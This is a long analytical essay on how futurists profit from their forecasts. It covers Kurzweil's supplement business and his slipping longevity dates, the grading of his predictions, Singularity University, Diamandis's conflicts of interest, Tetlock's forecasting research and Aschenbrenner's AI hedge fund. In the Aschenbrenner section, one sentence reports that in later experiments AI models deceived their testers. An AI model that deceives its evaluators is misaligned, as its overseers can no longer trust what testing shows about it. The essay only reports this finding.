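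Supplements are easiest to sell when customers are likely, but not certain, to live until the predicted breakthrough. A 60-year-old will almost certainly miss a breakthrough that is fifty years away, with or without supplements, and will probably live to see one due next year anyway. In 2005, the oldest baby boomers were nearly 60, so a date ten or fifteen years ahead was very well suited to selling them supplements.

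The argument also depends on the pills working. VanZile's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, a 2005 profile for the magazine of the supplement seller Life Extension, reproduced the doses recommended in *Fantastic Voyage*, many of them several times the official allowance. For vitamin E, the book advised 400 to 800 units a day, compared with an official allowance of 22 to 33. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that reviews the evidence on preventive medicine, advised against taking vitamin E to prevent heart disease or cancer, and found too little evidence to judge most other vitamins. Kurzweil had told Brown that the discouraging vitamin E studies tested only one of the vitamin's eight forms. That may be a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that a blend of all eight works.

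IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* said that Kurzweil's enterprises "ride on the credibility" of his vision. This seems truer of his lectures and courses than of his vitamins, because supplements can sell well without a forecast. AG1, which makes a powdered nutritional drink, told Fortune (2025) that it expected revenue of $600 million for 2024.

### How the date has moved

Kurzweil now predicts that people will reach longevity escape velocity around 2032. From then on, medical progress would add at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year they live. People would still die from accidents and violence.

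He has made similar predictions since at least 2001. The software engineer Dan Luu, who graded the forecasts of several well-known futurists, quotes an essay from that year in which Kurzweil predicted that "within ten years" life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year. VanZile quotes a prediction from 2005, and The Week's *The forever man* reports another from about 2013. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan* (2024), an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil gave a date of around 2030. MIT News reported that he gave the date as "roughly 2032" in a talk at MIT in October 2025.

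| Year of prediction | What Kurzweil expected | Date | His age then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Life expectancy rising by more than a year every year | 2011 | 63 |
| 2005 | Medicine able to stop and reverse ageing | 2015–2020 | 67–72 |
| 2013 | Medicine adding a year of life expectancy every year | 2028 | 80 |
| 2016 | The same | 2029 | 81 |
| 2024 | Escape velocity for "the most diligent and informed people" | 2030 | 82 |
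| 2025 | A full year back for every year lived | 2032 | 84 |

The wording varies, so the rows are not perfectly comparable, but the predicted date slipped by 21 years in the 24 years from 2001 to 2025. Luu complains that Kurzweil postpones it by more than one year per year. That was true up to 2016, when the date had slipped 18 years in 15. It has slipped only three years in the nine since then, so the predicted event has been getting closer.

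His best-known forecast about AI has been much steadier. For many years he has said that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse as convincingly as a person. AI has improved so quickly that this date no longer looks rash, and some people would call it cautious. Kurzweil has reason to cite that success, but it is better evidence that he understands computers than that he understands the body.

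He connects the two through what he calls the law of accelerating returns. It says that the capacity of an information technology, both in total and per dollar, grows exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project. Sceptics called it a failure when it had finished only 1 percent halfway through its fifteen years, but the amount of data was doubling every year, and seven more doublings finished the job. Kurzweil argues that medicine has become an information technology too, now that scientists can read and edit genes, so people who expect the next twenty years of medicine to resemble the last twenty will be badly wrong.

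Kurzweil's argument is weak where it moves from cheaper information to longer lives. A laboratory can read a genome thousands of times faster than before, but it still has to wait for people to age to learn whether a drug slows ageing. Kurzweil predicts that computer simulations will replace much of this waiting, and that by the end of the 2020s they will produce some key data on safety and effectiveness in hours instead of years. That would greatly reduce the main obstacle to his date. Ynetnews, reporting on the 2032 forecast this year, noted that most efforts to slow ageing are still in early studies of cells, animals or small groups of people.

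Life expectancy has not followed an exponential curve. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year. Luu found the actual figure was about 0.3 years for the world and 0.2 for the United States, and that growth since 1950 had been roughly linear or slower. Much of the world's gain came from preventing early deaths in poorer countries, so it is weak evidence of how long a healthy 80-year-old can live.

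### Grading the predictions

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they were within a few years of coming true. Together these make up 86 percent of the total. He rated 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

Some of Kurzweil's grades for his own predictions depend on a generous reading. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore music players as pins. He had also predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted cameras and music players as computers. He had a good answer to his critics on other points. They said he was wrong about telephones that translate speech, but several translation apps were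 on sale by December 2009.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to grade them. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* reports that eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each rated the statements in a different random order, on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group of volunteers on another website gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019. The 34 people who took part, 24 of whom rated every statement, produced 3,078 ratings.

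| Who graded | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |

Armstrong concluded from the first round that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Even 30 percent is better than chance for predictions as specific as these. After the second round, he suspected that most people writing in 1999 would have done a lot worse. He also praised Kurzweil for having the courage to write down dates.

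The volunteers had no obvious financial stake in the answer, which is an advantage over Kurzweil, but they weren't necessarily right whenever they disagreed with him. Some may not have known what was already on sale in 2009, and people can honestly disagree about vague predictions. The result also depends on how the grader divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would remain mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Someone who counted it as a single prediction would probably have marked it false.

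How strictly the predictions are graded matters just as much. Luu checked a different list, taken from Wikipedia, and gave Kurzweil a score of only 7 percent. The forecaster who writes the blog Hinesight, however, thought Kurzweil's own grades were "essentially sound", and had given his own forecasts from the 1990s a similar score. This may only show that futurists grade themselves leniently.

Kurzweil rarely attaches probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can calculate a proper Brier score for him. Leaving aside the statements that the nine volunteers could not decide, 48 percent of their ratings of his predictions for 2009 were favourable and 52 percent unfavourable. A reader who had treated all those predictions as certain in 1999 would have had a Brier score of about 0.52, worse than the 0.25 from giving each one a probability of 50 percent. The predictions still contained useful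 information about which technologies to watch.

Kurzweil's errors were more common in some fields than in others. Five of his predictions for 2019 were judged false by every volunteer who rated them. These were mostly about virtual reality, and one was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. A reader who had also graded the earlier predictions said that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. If that is right, his overall score overstates the accuracy of his forecasts about ageing.

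His defenders suggest that he gets the events right and the timing wrong. Most of his predictions concern technologies that will stay in use once they arrive, so his score for 2019 should rise over time. Two of them, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true in 2020, though because of a pandemic. But timing matters to supplement customers, because if the second bridge opens twenty years late, many of those who bought pills to reach it will have died.

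### Do futurists predict salvation in their own lifetimes?

Each date Kurzweil forecasts falls at an age he could reasonably hope to reach. Critics call this pattern the Maes–Garreau law. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed in 2007 that people predict wonderful technologies for the last years of their own lives, just in time to benefit. The law is named partly after Pattie Maes of MIT, who had collected public predictions that people would one day upload their minds to computers. The predicted dates reportedly matched the years the predictors turned seventy, but nobody kept the data.

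In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About nine would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, so the law evidently explains very little about these forecasts.

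AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test, which used a later version of the same data. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, older people would expect it much sooner than younger people do. But the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was –0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts adds that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death, so wishful thinking might have a stronger effect on forecasts of technologies that would, such as uploading. A cure for ageing is the clearest example of such a technology, but Armstrong and Sotala's data did not cover it.

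Kurzweil's dates do little to settle the matter, because a healthy middle-aged person who predicts anything within fifteen years will nearly always name a date within their own lifetime. A better test would compare many people who have predicted the end of ageing, to see whether those born later name later dates.

Armstrong and Sotala found a different pattern, with about a third of the expert predictions putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They mention a common explanation that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their career. Kurzweil has taken more risk by choosing nearer dates. In 2001 he put escape velocity ten years away, and that date passed without it. In 2025 he put it seven years away.

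### The case for sincerity

Kurzweil is unlikely to have invented his views on ageing to sell supplements. His father had a heart attack when Kurzweil was 15 and died seven years later, aged 58. Kurzweil has kept his father's letters, recordings and electricity bills, and hopes to use them to create an avatar of him. He was already rich when the supplement company opened. His first health book had come out eleven years earlier, and three years before the opening he had predicted that longevity escape velocity would be reached by 2011.

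He also follows his own advice. In 2005 he was taking 250 supplements a day and had a weekly intravenous infusion of phosphatidylcholine, a fat found in cell membranes. By 2015 he had cut the number to 100 because he had found forms that the body absorbs better. He told Daniel that this cost a few thousand dollars a year, and that his wife and children took supplements too. This suggests that he believes the products work.

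All this is good evidence that Kurzweil believes what he says, but it does little to show that he is right. The auditors and advisers in the experiments by Moore and colleagues also seemed to believe their biased judgements. Money may not be the strongest influence on him. Someone who dreads death, and has lost his father to a disease he expects to inherit, has a powerful reason to find the evidence for a cure convincing, even without a company.

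Kurzweil cannot learn much about the supplements by taking them, because he has also changed his diet, exercised and monitored dozens of blood levels, and he cannot separate the supplements' effect from the rest. He told Brown that tests of memory, reaction time and similar abilities had put his biological age at 38 when he was 40, and at 40 when he was 57. At 67 he told Daniel that it was in the late forties and "hasn't moved that much". If the tests were comparable, his biological age rose by two years in the first 17 years and by perhaps eight in the next ten. They may not have been, and he admitted that people could dispute their validity.

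### Bryan Johnson and David Sinclair

Bryan Johnson, another prominent advocate of longer life, has a similar conflict of interest. He made his fortune when he sold the payments company Braintree for $800 million in 2013. He now follows an elaborate health regime, publishes his own test results and sells supplements and food through a company called Blueprint. His slogan, "Don't Die", has much the same appeal as Kurzweil's bridges. Johnson told Wired in July 2025 that he had come close to shutting or selling Blueprint because the business made people take his ideas less seriously.

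David Sinclair, a geneticist at Harvard, has founded several companies to develop treatments for ageing. One of them, Sirtris, worked on drugs related to resveratrol, a substance in red wine that is also among the "supernutrients" in *Fantastic Voyage*. Sirtris's original shareholders received their money before the main trials were complete, when the pharmaceutical company GlaxoSmithKline bought the company for $720 million in 2008. Their gain therefore didn't depend on trials showing that the drugs worked, although a drug company normally needs such evidence before it can sell a product. GlaxoSmithKline later abandoned the resveratrol drug and closed Sirtris's offices.

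Sinclair has colleagues who can hold him to account. In 2024 he stepped down as president of an academy of longevity researchers after other members objected to a press release that quoted him and claimed a supplement had reversed ageing in dogs. Kurzweil answers to no comparable professional body.

A supplement company can also choose to test its products. Leonard Guarente, an MIT biologist, co-founded Elysium, which planned placebo-controlled trials and recruited six Nobel laureates as advisers, according to the MIT Alumni Association. The trials were to measure blood sugar, inflammation and sleep, among other things. The company risked losing sales if the results were bad, but even good results would not show that customers live longer.

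### Rules for pills and rules for forecasts

Under a 1994 US law, companies can sell most supplements without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They may claim that a product supports a normal function of the body if they have evidence, notify the FDA and print a disclaimer, but they may not claim that it treats or prevents a disease. The Federal Trade Commission also requires advertisers to have scientific evidence for their health claims. The European Union is stricter and generally allows only health claims that it has authorised.

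These rules let companies imply benefits that they may not state outright. The FDA does not treat ordinary ageing as a disease, so "supports healthy ageing" can be a lawful claim even though "prevents Alzheimer's" would not be. The manufacturer Vitaquest advises longevity brands to use "compliant, carefully structured messaging". Enforcement can also come too late. The Rose Sheet's *Supplement Cognitive Claims Remain Online, But Closed Firm Off NAD Hook* describes a company that shut down after an advertising-industry review challenged its claims, many of which remained on websites it did not own.

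No such rules apply to a forecast in a book. Regulators could have demanded evidence if Ray & Terry's had printed "keeps you alive until ageing ends" on a bottle, but Kurzweil can publish the same idea in *Fantastic Voyage* because US law protects an author's opinions about the future. The 1994 statute also lets shops use some publications to help sell supplements, as long as the publications are not misleading, do not promote a particular brand and form part of a balanced selection. A business can therefore make modest claims on its labels while readers find a more exciting reason to buy in its founder's book.

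Authors could address this gap by stating, next to the prediction, what they sell to people who believe it. Licensing forecasts would be a broader remedy, but a bad idea. Regulators don't know when ageing will end either, and a rule strict enough to stop a wrong prediction would also stop useful speculation.

### How much weight the 2032 date deserves

Kurzweil's results on the five questions are mixed. Publishers, lecture audiences, supplement customers and Google have all paid him, so he has never depended on a single source. Apart from the money from his inventions, most of this income has depended on people believing his forecasts. He therefore has a financial reason to forecast dates close enough to excite an audience, and all his failed dates for ageing were too early. But his fear of death also favours early dates, and he made the 2001 forecast before the supplement company existed,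 so money is probably not the main cause.

Kurzweil has given up little for his forecasts except some respectability. He deserves credit for naming dates, because this has allowed strangers to prove him wrong, but he has made less use of their corrections. The agency Speakers Inc still advertises his "stunning 86% accuracy rate" on its page *Ray Kurzweil*. That figure comes from his own grading, and neither group of volunteers came close to confirming it.

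Kurzweil's prediction of longevity escape velocity for 2032 is mostly what anyone would have expected him to say. Suppose he would predict it within a decade or so 98 percent of the time if it were coming, and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. A reader who had given it a 5 percent chance of arriving in that time should then raise that estimate to about 5.4 percent. His reasons deserve more attention than his confidence, especially his argument that AI can replace slow trials with fast simulations, and readers can judge those reasons without trusting him.

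They will also be able to check the result. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, or rises about 9 percent a year. For a person's risk to stop rising with age, death rates at every age would have to fall by about 8 percent every year. In rich countries they have usually fallen by 1 or 2 percent a year. If most people reach escape velocity in 2032, ordinary population statistics will show it within a year or two. If only "the most diligent and informed people" reach it, as Kurzweil wrote in 2024, the result will be much harder to check, because nobody publishes death rates for that group.

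## Singularity University: selling talks and courses about the future

Lectures and courses depend on a forecast more directly than vitamins do, because the forecast is much of what the customer buys. Kurzweil entered that business in 2008, when he and Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which has no accreditation. Diamandis is an entrepreneur best known for XPRIZE, a foundation that offers large prizes for technical feats such as private spaceflight. He had read *The Singularity Is Near* and decided that space was the wrong thing to work on. *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (Friend, 2025) compares the university to a weeklong business degree in technologies that are about to arrive, and names Larry Page, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk among its funders and supporters.

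### From summer school to company

The university began as a nonprofit whose first main offering was a ten-week summer programme on using technology to tackle global problems. Its corporate sponsors included Google, Nokia, Autodesk and Genentech. In 2013 it became a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and from then on it had to satisfy shareholders as well as sponsors and students.

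In February 2018 a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation reported allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination at the organisation. It also reported that Google had ended a grant of $1.5 million a year, and that some faculty were unhappy about the focus on profit. The chief executive replied within two days in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He wrote that many of the accusations concerned the earlier nonprofit and people who had since left, and that outside audits had repeatedly found the organisation's employment practices compliant. He said Google had reduced its funding for the summer programme because the university had already decided to suspend and redesign it, and he attributed 14 job losses to that decision rather than to the loss of Google's money.

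Both accounts say that Google cut its support, but they differ on why. The allegations of misconduct are serious but have little bearing on whether the faculty's forecasts were right. The finances are more relevant, because an organisation that loses a large sponsor has to sell more courses or find more investors. Singularity University raised $32 million from investors in 2018. But Nail left the following year and the company planned to cut staff, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*.

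The company still runs courses. Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* advertises five days at a hotel in Mountain View, California, in May 2027 for $15,900, excluding travel and accommodation. A full group of 120 would bring in about $1.9 million before any group discounts. The first session teaches executives to recognise exponential growth, and a later one covers longer lives and the merging of minds with machines, which are Kurzweil's themes. But other sessions cover finance, energy and using AI in a company, and one is advertised as cutting through the hype about self-driving cars. An executive could learn something useful from these even if Kurzweil is wrong about 2045.

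Singularity University's South African partner has moved further from prediction. TechSmart (2026) reported that the partner had relaunched its executive programme as a twelve-month course on turning experiments with AI into measurable results. Customers can judge such a course within a year or two.

Singularity University uses measures of satisfaction to show that its five-day programme works. It reports that more than 92 percent of attendees found the programme good for their development and more than 80 percent could apply what they learned. The company has taught more than 15,000 people since 2008, and it could ask its early students which of the predictions they heard in class have come true.

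### Abundance360

Diamandis grew frustrated with Singularity University and in 2013 started Abundance360, a membership programme for entrepreneurs and investors. Friend writes that the two were so similar that the university was nearly forced to buy it. Abundance360's *Abundance Application* lists three prices for 2026–27. For $12,500 a year, members get workshops and can watch the annual summit online. For $27,500 they can attend in person, and for $55,000 they also get front-row seats, private lunches and direct access to Diamandis. If all of its more than 600 members paid these prices, the programme would take in at least $7.5 million a year, but some pay discounted rates.

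Abundance360 charges members automatically each February for the following membership year unless they cancel, so they pay before they hear that year's predictions and long before anyone can check them. Many may not mind, because they are also paying to meet one another. Joe Polish, a marketer who helped to launch the programme, told Friend that "scarcity and fear of missing out" really drive the events. A forecast of rapid change creates that fear even if the forecast is wrong.

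Some of the marketing does promise accuracy. One Singularity University offer included a framework "for predicting exponential trends 12-36 months before your competition". The framework is Diamandis's "six Ds", a series of stages he thinks digital technologies go through. In the second stage, "deceptive", growth is exponential but still too small to notice. Many technologies that succeeded looked like that at first, but so did many that failed, and an investor cannot tell them apart by the label alone. Predictions one to three years ahead are easy to check, so a dated list of past predictions, right and wrong, would be much better evidence than testimonials.

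### Why a memorable talk pays

According to Friend, Diamandis charges $70,000 for a speech near his home in California, $100,000 for one on the East Coast and $250,000 for one abroad. Diamandis explained that he measures everything by how long it keeps him away from his children. His time is scarce because many people want to hear him, and they can want to hear him without having checked any of his predictions.

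O'Keefe (2007) reported in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* that Kurzweil charged $25,000 a speech and had given 40 the year before, which comes to $1 million. About 400 people heard him at a conference in April 2007, so at that price his fee would have been about $63 per listener. An organiser can recover that from ticket sales if the speaker is famous enough to attract an audience. Whether the speaker is invited back depends on how the audience liked the talk, which the organiser knows within days.

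His current fee of $75,000 to $100,000 is roughly double his 2007 fee, adjusted for inflation. Over the same period, volunteers judged most of his predictions for 2009 and 2019 false or doubtful. Showmanship doesn't fully explain the rise, because his AI forecasts look much better now than they did in 2007.

Companies that buy forecasts for serious use often don't check their accuracy either. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock complain that governments and corporations spend huge sums on forecasts and almost nothing on finding out whether they are accurate. They recount that the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young army statistician in the Second World War, found that the month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

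The economist Robin Hanson had a similar experience when he tried to sell companies internal betting markets on their own sales and deadlines. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he writes that the companies usually agreed the markets were cheap and more accurate, but still weren't interested. He had also heard that a large media firm dropped a project to collect pundits' track records because readers didn't care. Hanson was selling the markets, so he may have underrated the companies' other reasons for refusing. But if he is right, speakers would gain little from becoming more accurate.

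### Tetlock's experts

The best evidence on whether attention goes to accurate forecasters comes from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Between 1984 and 2003 he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people, including officials, professors and journalists, according to his summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. The blogger ayjay (2010) quotes 82,361, which probably counts the probability given to each answer separately, since most questions had three possible answers.

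In a typical question from *Expert Political Judgment*, experts divided ten points among three outcomes to show how likely they thought it was that a country's economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. Tetlock then scored them on calibration and discrimination. Events that calibrated forecasters call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Forecasters who discriminate well give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

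For yes-or-no questions, the two measures combine to give the Brier score:

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + *C* − *D*

Here *b* is the share of events that occurred. *C* is the calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred. *D* is discrimination, the average squared gap between how often each group of events occurred and *b*.

Suppose a pundit calls 100 events 90 percent likely and another 100 events 10 percent likely. Sixty of the first group happen and 20 of the second, so *b* is 0.4, *C* is 0.05, *D* is 0.04 and the pundit's score is 0.25. A colleague who gives every event a 40 percent chance scores 0.24, which is slightly better. The pundit can tell likely events from unlikely ones, and would have scored 0.20 by saying 60 and 20 percent, but overconfidence cancels out the advantage.

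Tetlock's experts did only slightly better than chance on average, and were usually less accurate than simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue. But they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, so the results are a poor argument for ignoring experts and trusting one's own guesses.

The better experts differed from the worse in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed the names "hedgehog" and "fox" from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything and often call events certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many ideas, change direction mid-argument and say "however" a lot. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own field.

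Kurzweil and Diamandis look like what Tetlock calls hedgehogs, because both apply one idea, exponential growth, to computers, medicine, energy and much else. A hedgehog whose idea fits the subject can still be right when most foxes, who draw on many ideas, are wrong, and exponential growth has been a good guide to computing. But Tetlock found that hedgehogs forecast less accurately than foxes on average, which is a reason to be more careful about applying the same idea to biology.

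### Does fame cause overconfidence?

Tetlock also found that experts with the biggest media profiles tended to be less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Begley goes further in *why pundits get things wrong*, calling fame the best predictor of inaccuracy.

The simplest explanation is that journalists and conference organisers choose forceful, decisive speakers, who are more often hedgehogs. But fame could also cause overconfidence. An expert who gets invitations for making bold statements learns to make more of them, and one who hears applause every week may start to feel unusually perceptive.

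A correlation can't separate these explanations; researchers would have to score the same people before and after they became famous. However, some evidence suggests that confidence isn't just a fixed trait that producers look for. From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock helped to run a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. He and Gardner suggest that even opinionated hedgehogs become more cautious when they expect someone to compare their accuracy with their rivals'. If so, public scoring could improve famous forecasters as well as help audiences avoid the bad ones.

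Listeners should move a speaker's forecast of 95 percent some way back towards 50 percent, whether fame made the speaker overconfident or overconfidence made the speaker famous. How far is uncertain, because Tetlock studied politics and economics, not technology. According to CXO Advisory, forecasters who did better on short-term questions also did better on long-term ones, so a futurist's record on next year's events is better evidence about their forecasts for 2045 than it might seem.

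### Sceptics on the same circuit

People who doubt the futurists sell books and talks too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of today's AI systems, wrote *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) and has a newsletter with paid subscriptions. His earnings from them aren't public. Like Diamandis's members, his subscribers pay before anyone can test his longer-range claims. Readers who subscribe to hear that AI is overrated may leave if the writer decides it isn't, so sceptics go against their own financial interest when they concede that AI has improved faster than expected.

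Scepticism about forecasting also sells. Gardner's *Clear, Confident, And Wrong* criticises confident experts on a website that also promotes his books, which have been published in 26 countries. He wrote one of them, *Superforecasting*, with Tetlock, so both men gain if readers believe that most pundits are bad at prediction and that some people can do much better. They can fairly answer that Tetlock's team beat other universities by a wide margin in the intelligence agency's tournament.

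According to O'Keefe, Mitch Kapor, who co-founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 in 2002 that no computer would show human-level consciousness by 2029. Both men deserve credit for the bet, but the stake is too small to make either of them much more careful. Five years later, Kurzweil was charging more than that for a single speech.

### A "walking conflict of interest"

Diamandis has many financial interests in his predictions besides speaking fees. He co-founded Fountain Life, a chain of longevity clinics that charges $21,500 a year, and he is a partner in venture funds that invest in AI and biotechnology. Friend describes how these interests overlapped in Immunis, a company developing an injection to rebuild muscle. Diamandis's fund had invested in it, he had presented it to wealthy clients on a $70,000 tour, and Fountain Life was about to try the injection on 200 patients.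 Immunis was also competing for an XPRIZE.

Diamandis told Friend, "I'm a walking conflict of interest, but I announce them!" In Cain's experiments, announcing a conflict often left listeners worse off because they discounted the advice too little. XPRIZE went further than disclosure. Jamie Justice, who runs its longevity prize, said it had legally removed Diamandis from the judging and made him tone down his claims about Fountain Life. Diamandis also agreed to donate his $250,000 annual salary as chairman to the prize for five years. That is a real sacrifice of about $1.25 million in total, although at his rates he could recover the money by giving one speech abroad each year.

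The prize itself rewards accurate claims rather than persuasive talks. It offers up to $81 million for a treatment that makes people's muscles, brains and immune systems work as they did twenty years earlier. Teams have until 2030 to show this in a one-year trial on people aged 50 to 80. Winning would not prove that the patients will live longer.

His venture funds fall in between. One, Bold Capital, has $600 million invested, and its investors can gain on paper when other people become more optimistic about AI or longevity. But they usually have to wait years to take their money out, and by then a company may have failed. Diamandis also has partners who can turn down his deals. Bold's managing partner told Friend that the firm's investors are very happy that it doesn't do all of them.

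Nearly all these interests are reasons to predict large changes soon. Diamandis does seem to believe such predictions, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that he spends $120,000 a year trying to live longer. But he is lenient in judging other people's forecasts. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, speculated that AI might double the human lifespan within five to ten years, Diamandis began quoting this as confirmation, although Amodei's expertise is in AI and he had attached caveats.

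Singularity University depends less than Diamandis does on any one prediction. Many companies pay it, and it can replace an outdated lecture before the next group arrives. This protects it from the consequences of being wrong, but also gives it less reason to defend a particular date.

An audience should give little weight to predictions of abundance from either of them, and more to what they admit when it doesn't help them. Diamandis told Friend that "we don't really understand the biology of aging yet" and that much of the early research hadn't worked out. He also gave a clearer test than most paid speakers offer their audiences, saying he would count it as a failure if everyone had not gained twenty to thirty more healthy years within the next twenty-five.

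## Leopold Aschenbrenner: from an essay on superintelligence to a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund in 2024, after OpenAI fired him from a team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He called it Situational Awareness, the title of an essay he published that June about how soon such systems would arrive. A hedge fund is a private investment pool for rich people and institutions that can borrow to enlarge its bets and can also bet that prices will fall. Its investors see how it has performed every month, while Diamandis's audiences may wait decades to learn whether he was right.

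### The essay and its forecasts

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He treated this as roughly the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. He argued that many copies of such a system could then speed up AI research and produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, by the end of the decade.

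Aschenbrenner extended two trends. The computing power used to train the leading models had been growing about 3.2-fold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of computing about 3.2 times more effective each year. Together these give a tenfold increase every year. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so by the end of 2027 the total increase would be about 100,000-fold. Aschenbrenner thought that a similar increase had separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. Another such jump might produce an expert. Anyone can check the growth in computing, but the 2027 date also depends on the comparison with schoolchildren, which is a judgement.

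| Forecast of June 2024 | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces many college graduates | 2025–26 | Correct |
| One training cluster draws about 1 gigawatt and costs tens of billions of dollars | 2026 | Roughly on time |
| A big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | Google had not by May |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher or engineer | 2027 | A year left |
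| The US government runs an AGI project | 2027–28 | Little sign of it by May |
| AI worldwide uses as much electricity as the US produces | 2030 | Probably too high |
| Superintelligence | 2030 | Open |

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) judged that most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure were right or on course by May 2026. When Aschenbrenner wrote the essay, the best model scored about 60 percent on a test of graduate-level science, and people with doctorates in the subject scored about 80. He expected AI to master the test within a generation or two of models, and one model has since scored 94 percent. He also predicted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would sell over $200 billion of products in 2025, though he thought most analysts expected at most $130 billion. Nvidia's sales passed $200 billion in the financial year that ended in January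 2026.

His political forecasts did much worse. He expected the government to absorb the leading AI companies and build a coalition of democracies, but by May it had done neither, and it had loosened controls on chip exports. Dubach also thinks Aschenbrenner's optimism about controlling AI is harder to justify now, because models deceived their testers in later experiments. He adds that readers of chip companies' presentations could have worked out most of the correct forecasts, although few people had combined them into one story with dates.

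The clusters of chips that companies use to train AI models have grown a little more slowly than Aschenbrenner predicted. OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas, which Aigazine describes as a 1-gigawatt facility costing $32 billion, fits his forecast for 2026. But Pilz, Rahman and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, computing power would multiply by about 1,500 over the eight years to 2030, compared with 10,000 at the rate he predicted. The researchers were writing for Epoch AI, a research group that has received a grant from Aschenbrenner.

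Aschenbrenner was right that electricity would become a serious constraint, but he probably underestimated how long companies would take to overcome it. He thought they could build gas power plants in about two years. Dubach reports six-year waits for large turbines, and SemiAnalysis expects the US to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* estimates that US data centres now in development could use more than 800 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 19 percent of what the country produced when Aschenbrenner wrote. Even if other countries built three times as much, the total would fall short of his figure for 2030.

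### What Aschenbrenner disclosed

Aschenbrenner announced his investment firm openly, but some readers of the essay could easily have missed it. He wrote on the *About* page of the essay's website that he had recently founded a firm focused on AGI, and named its main backers as Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. A note at the end of the essay's introduction mentions his old job at OpenAI but not the firm, and the downloadable version opens with the same note.

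The omission matters because the essay contains something close to a share tip. At the end of *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner leaves the implications for Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC "as an exercise for the reader", then hints that their shares are still far too cheap. Dubach points out that financial analysts normally have to disclose their interests, but that the rules don't cover essays. Within weeks, Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) did tell readers that he was an AI investor and "not a disinterested party".

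### From $225 million to $45 billion, and back to $10 billion

The Collisons put $225 million into the fund in 2024, according to Valyu (2026). It bought shares in chip makers, power companies and data-centre businesses, and bet against industries that AI might hurt. In a Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner, Goldman (2025) reported that the fund gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025 and had grown to more than $1.5 billion by October.

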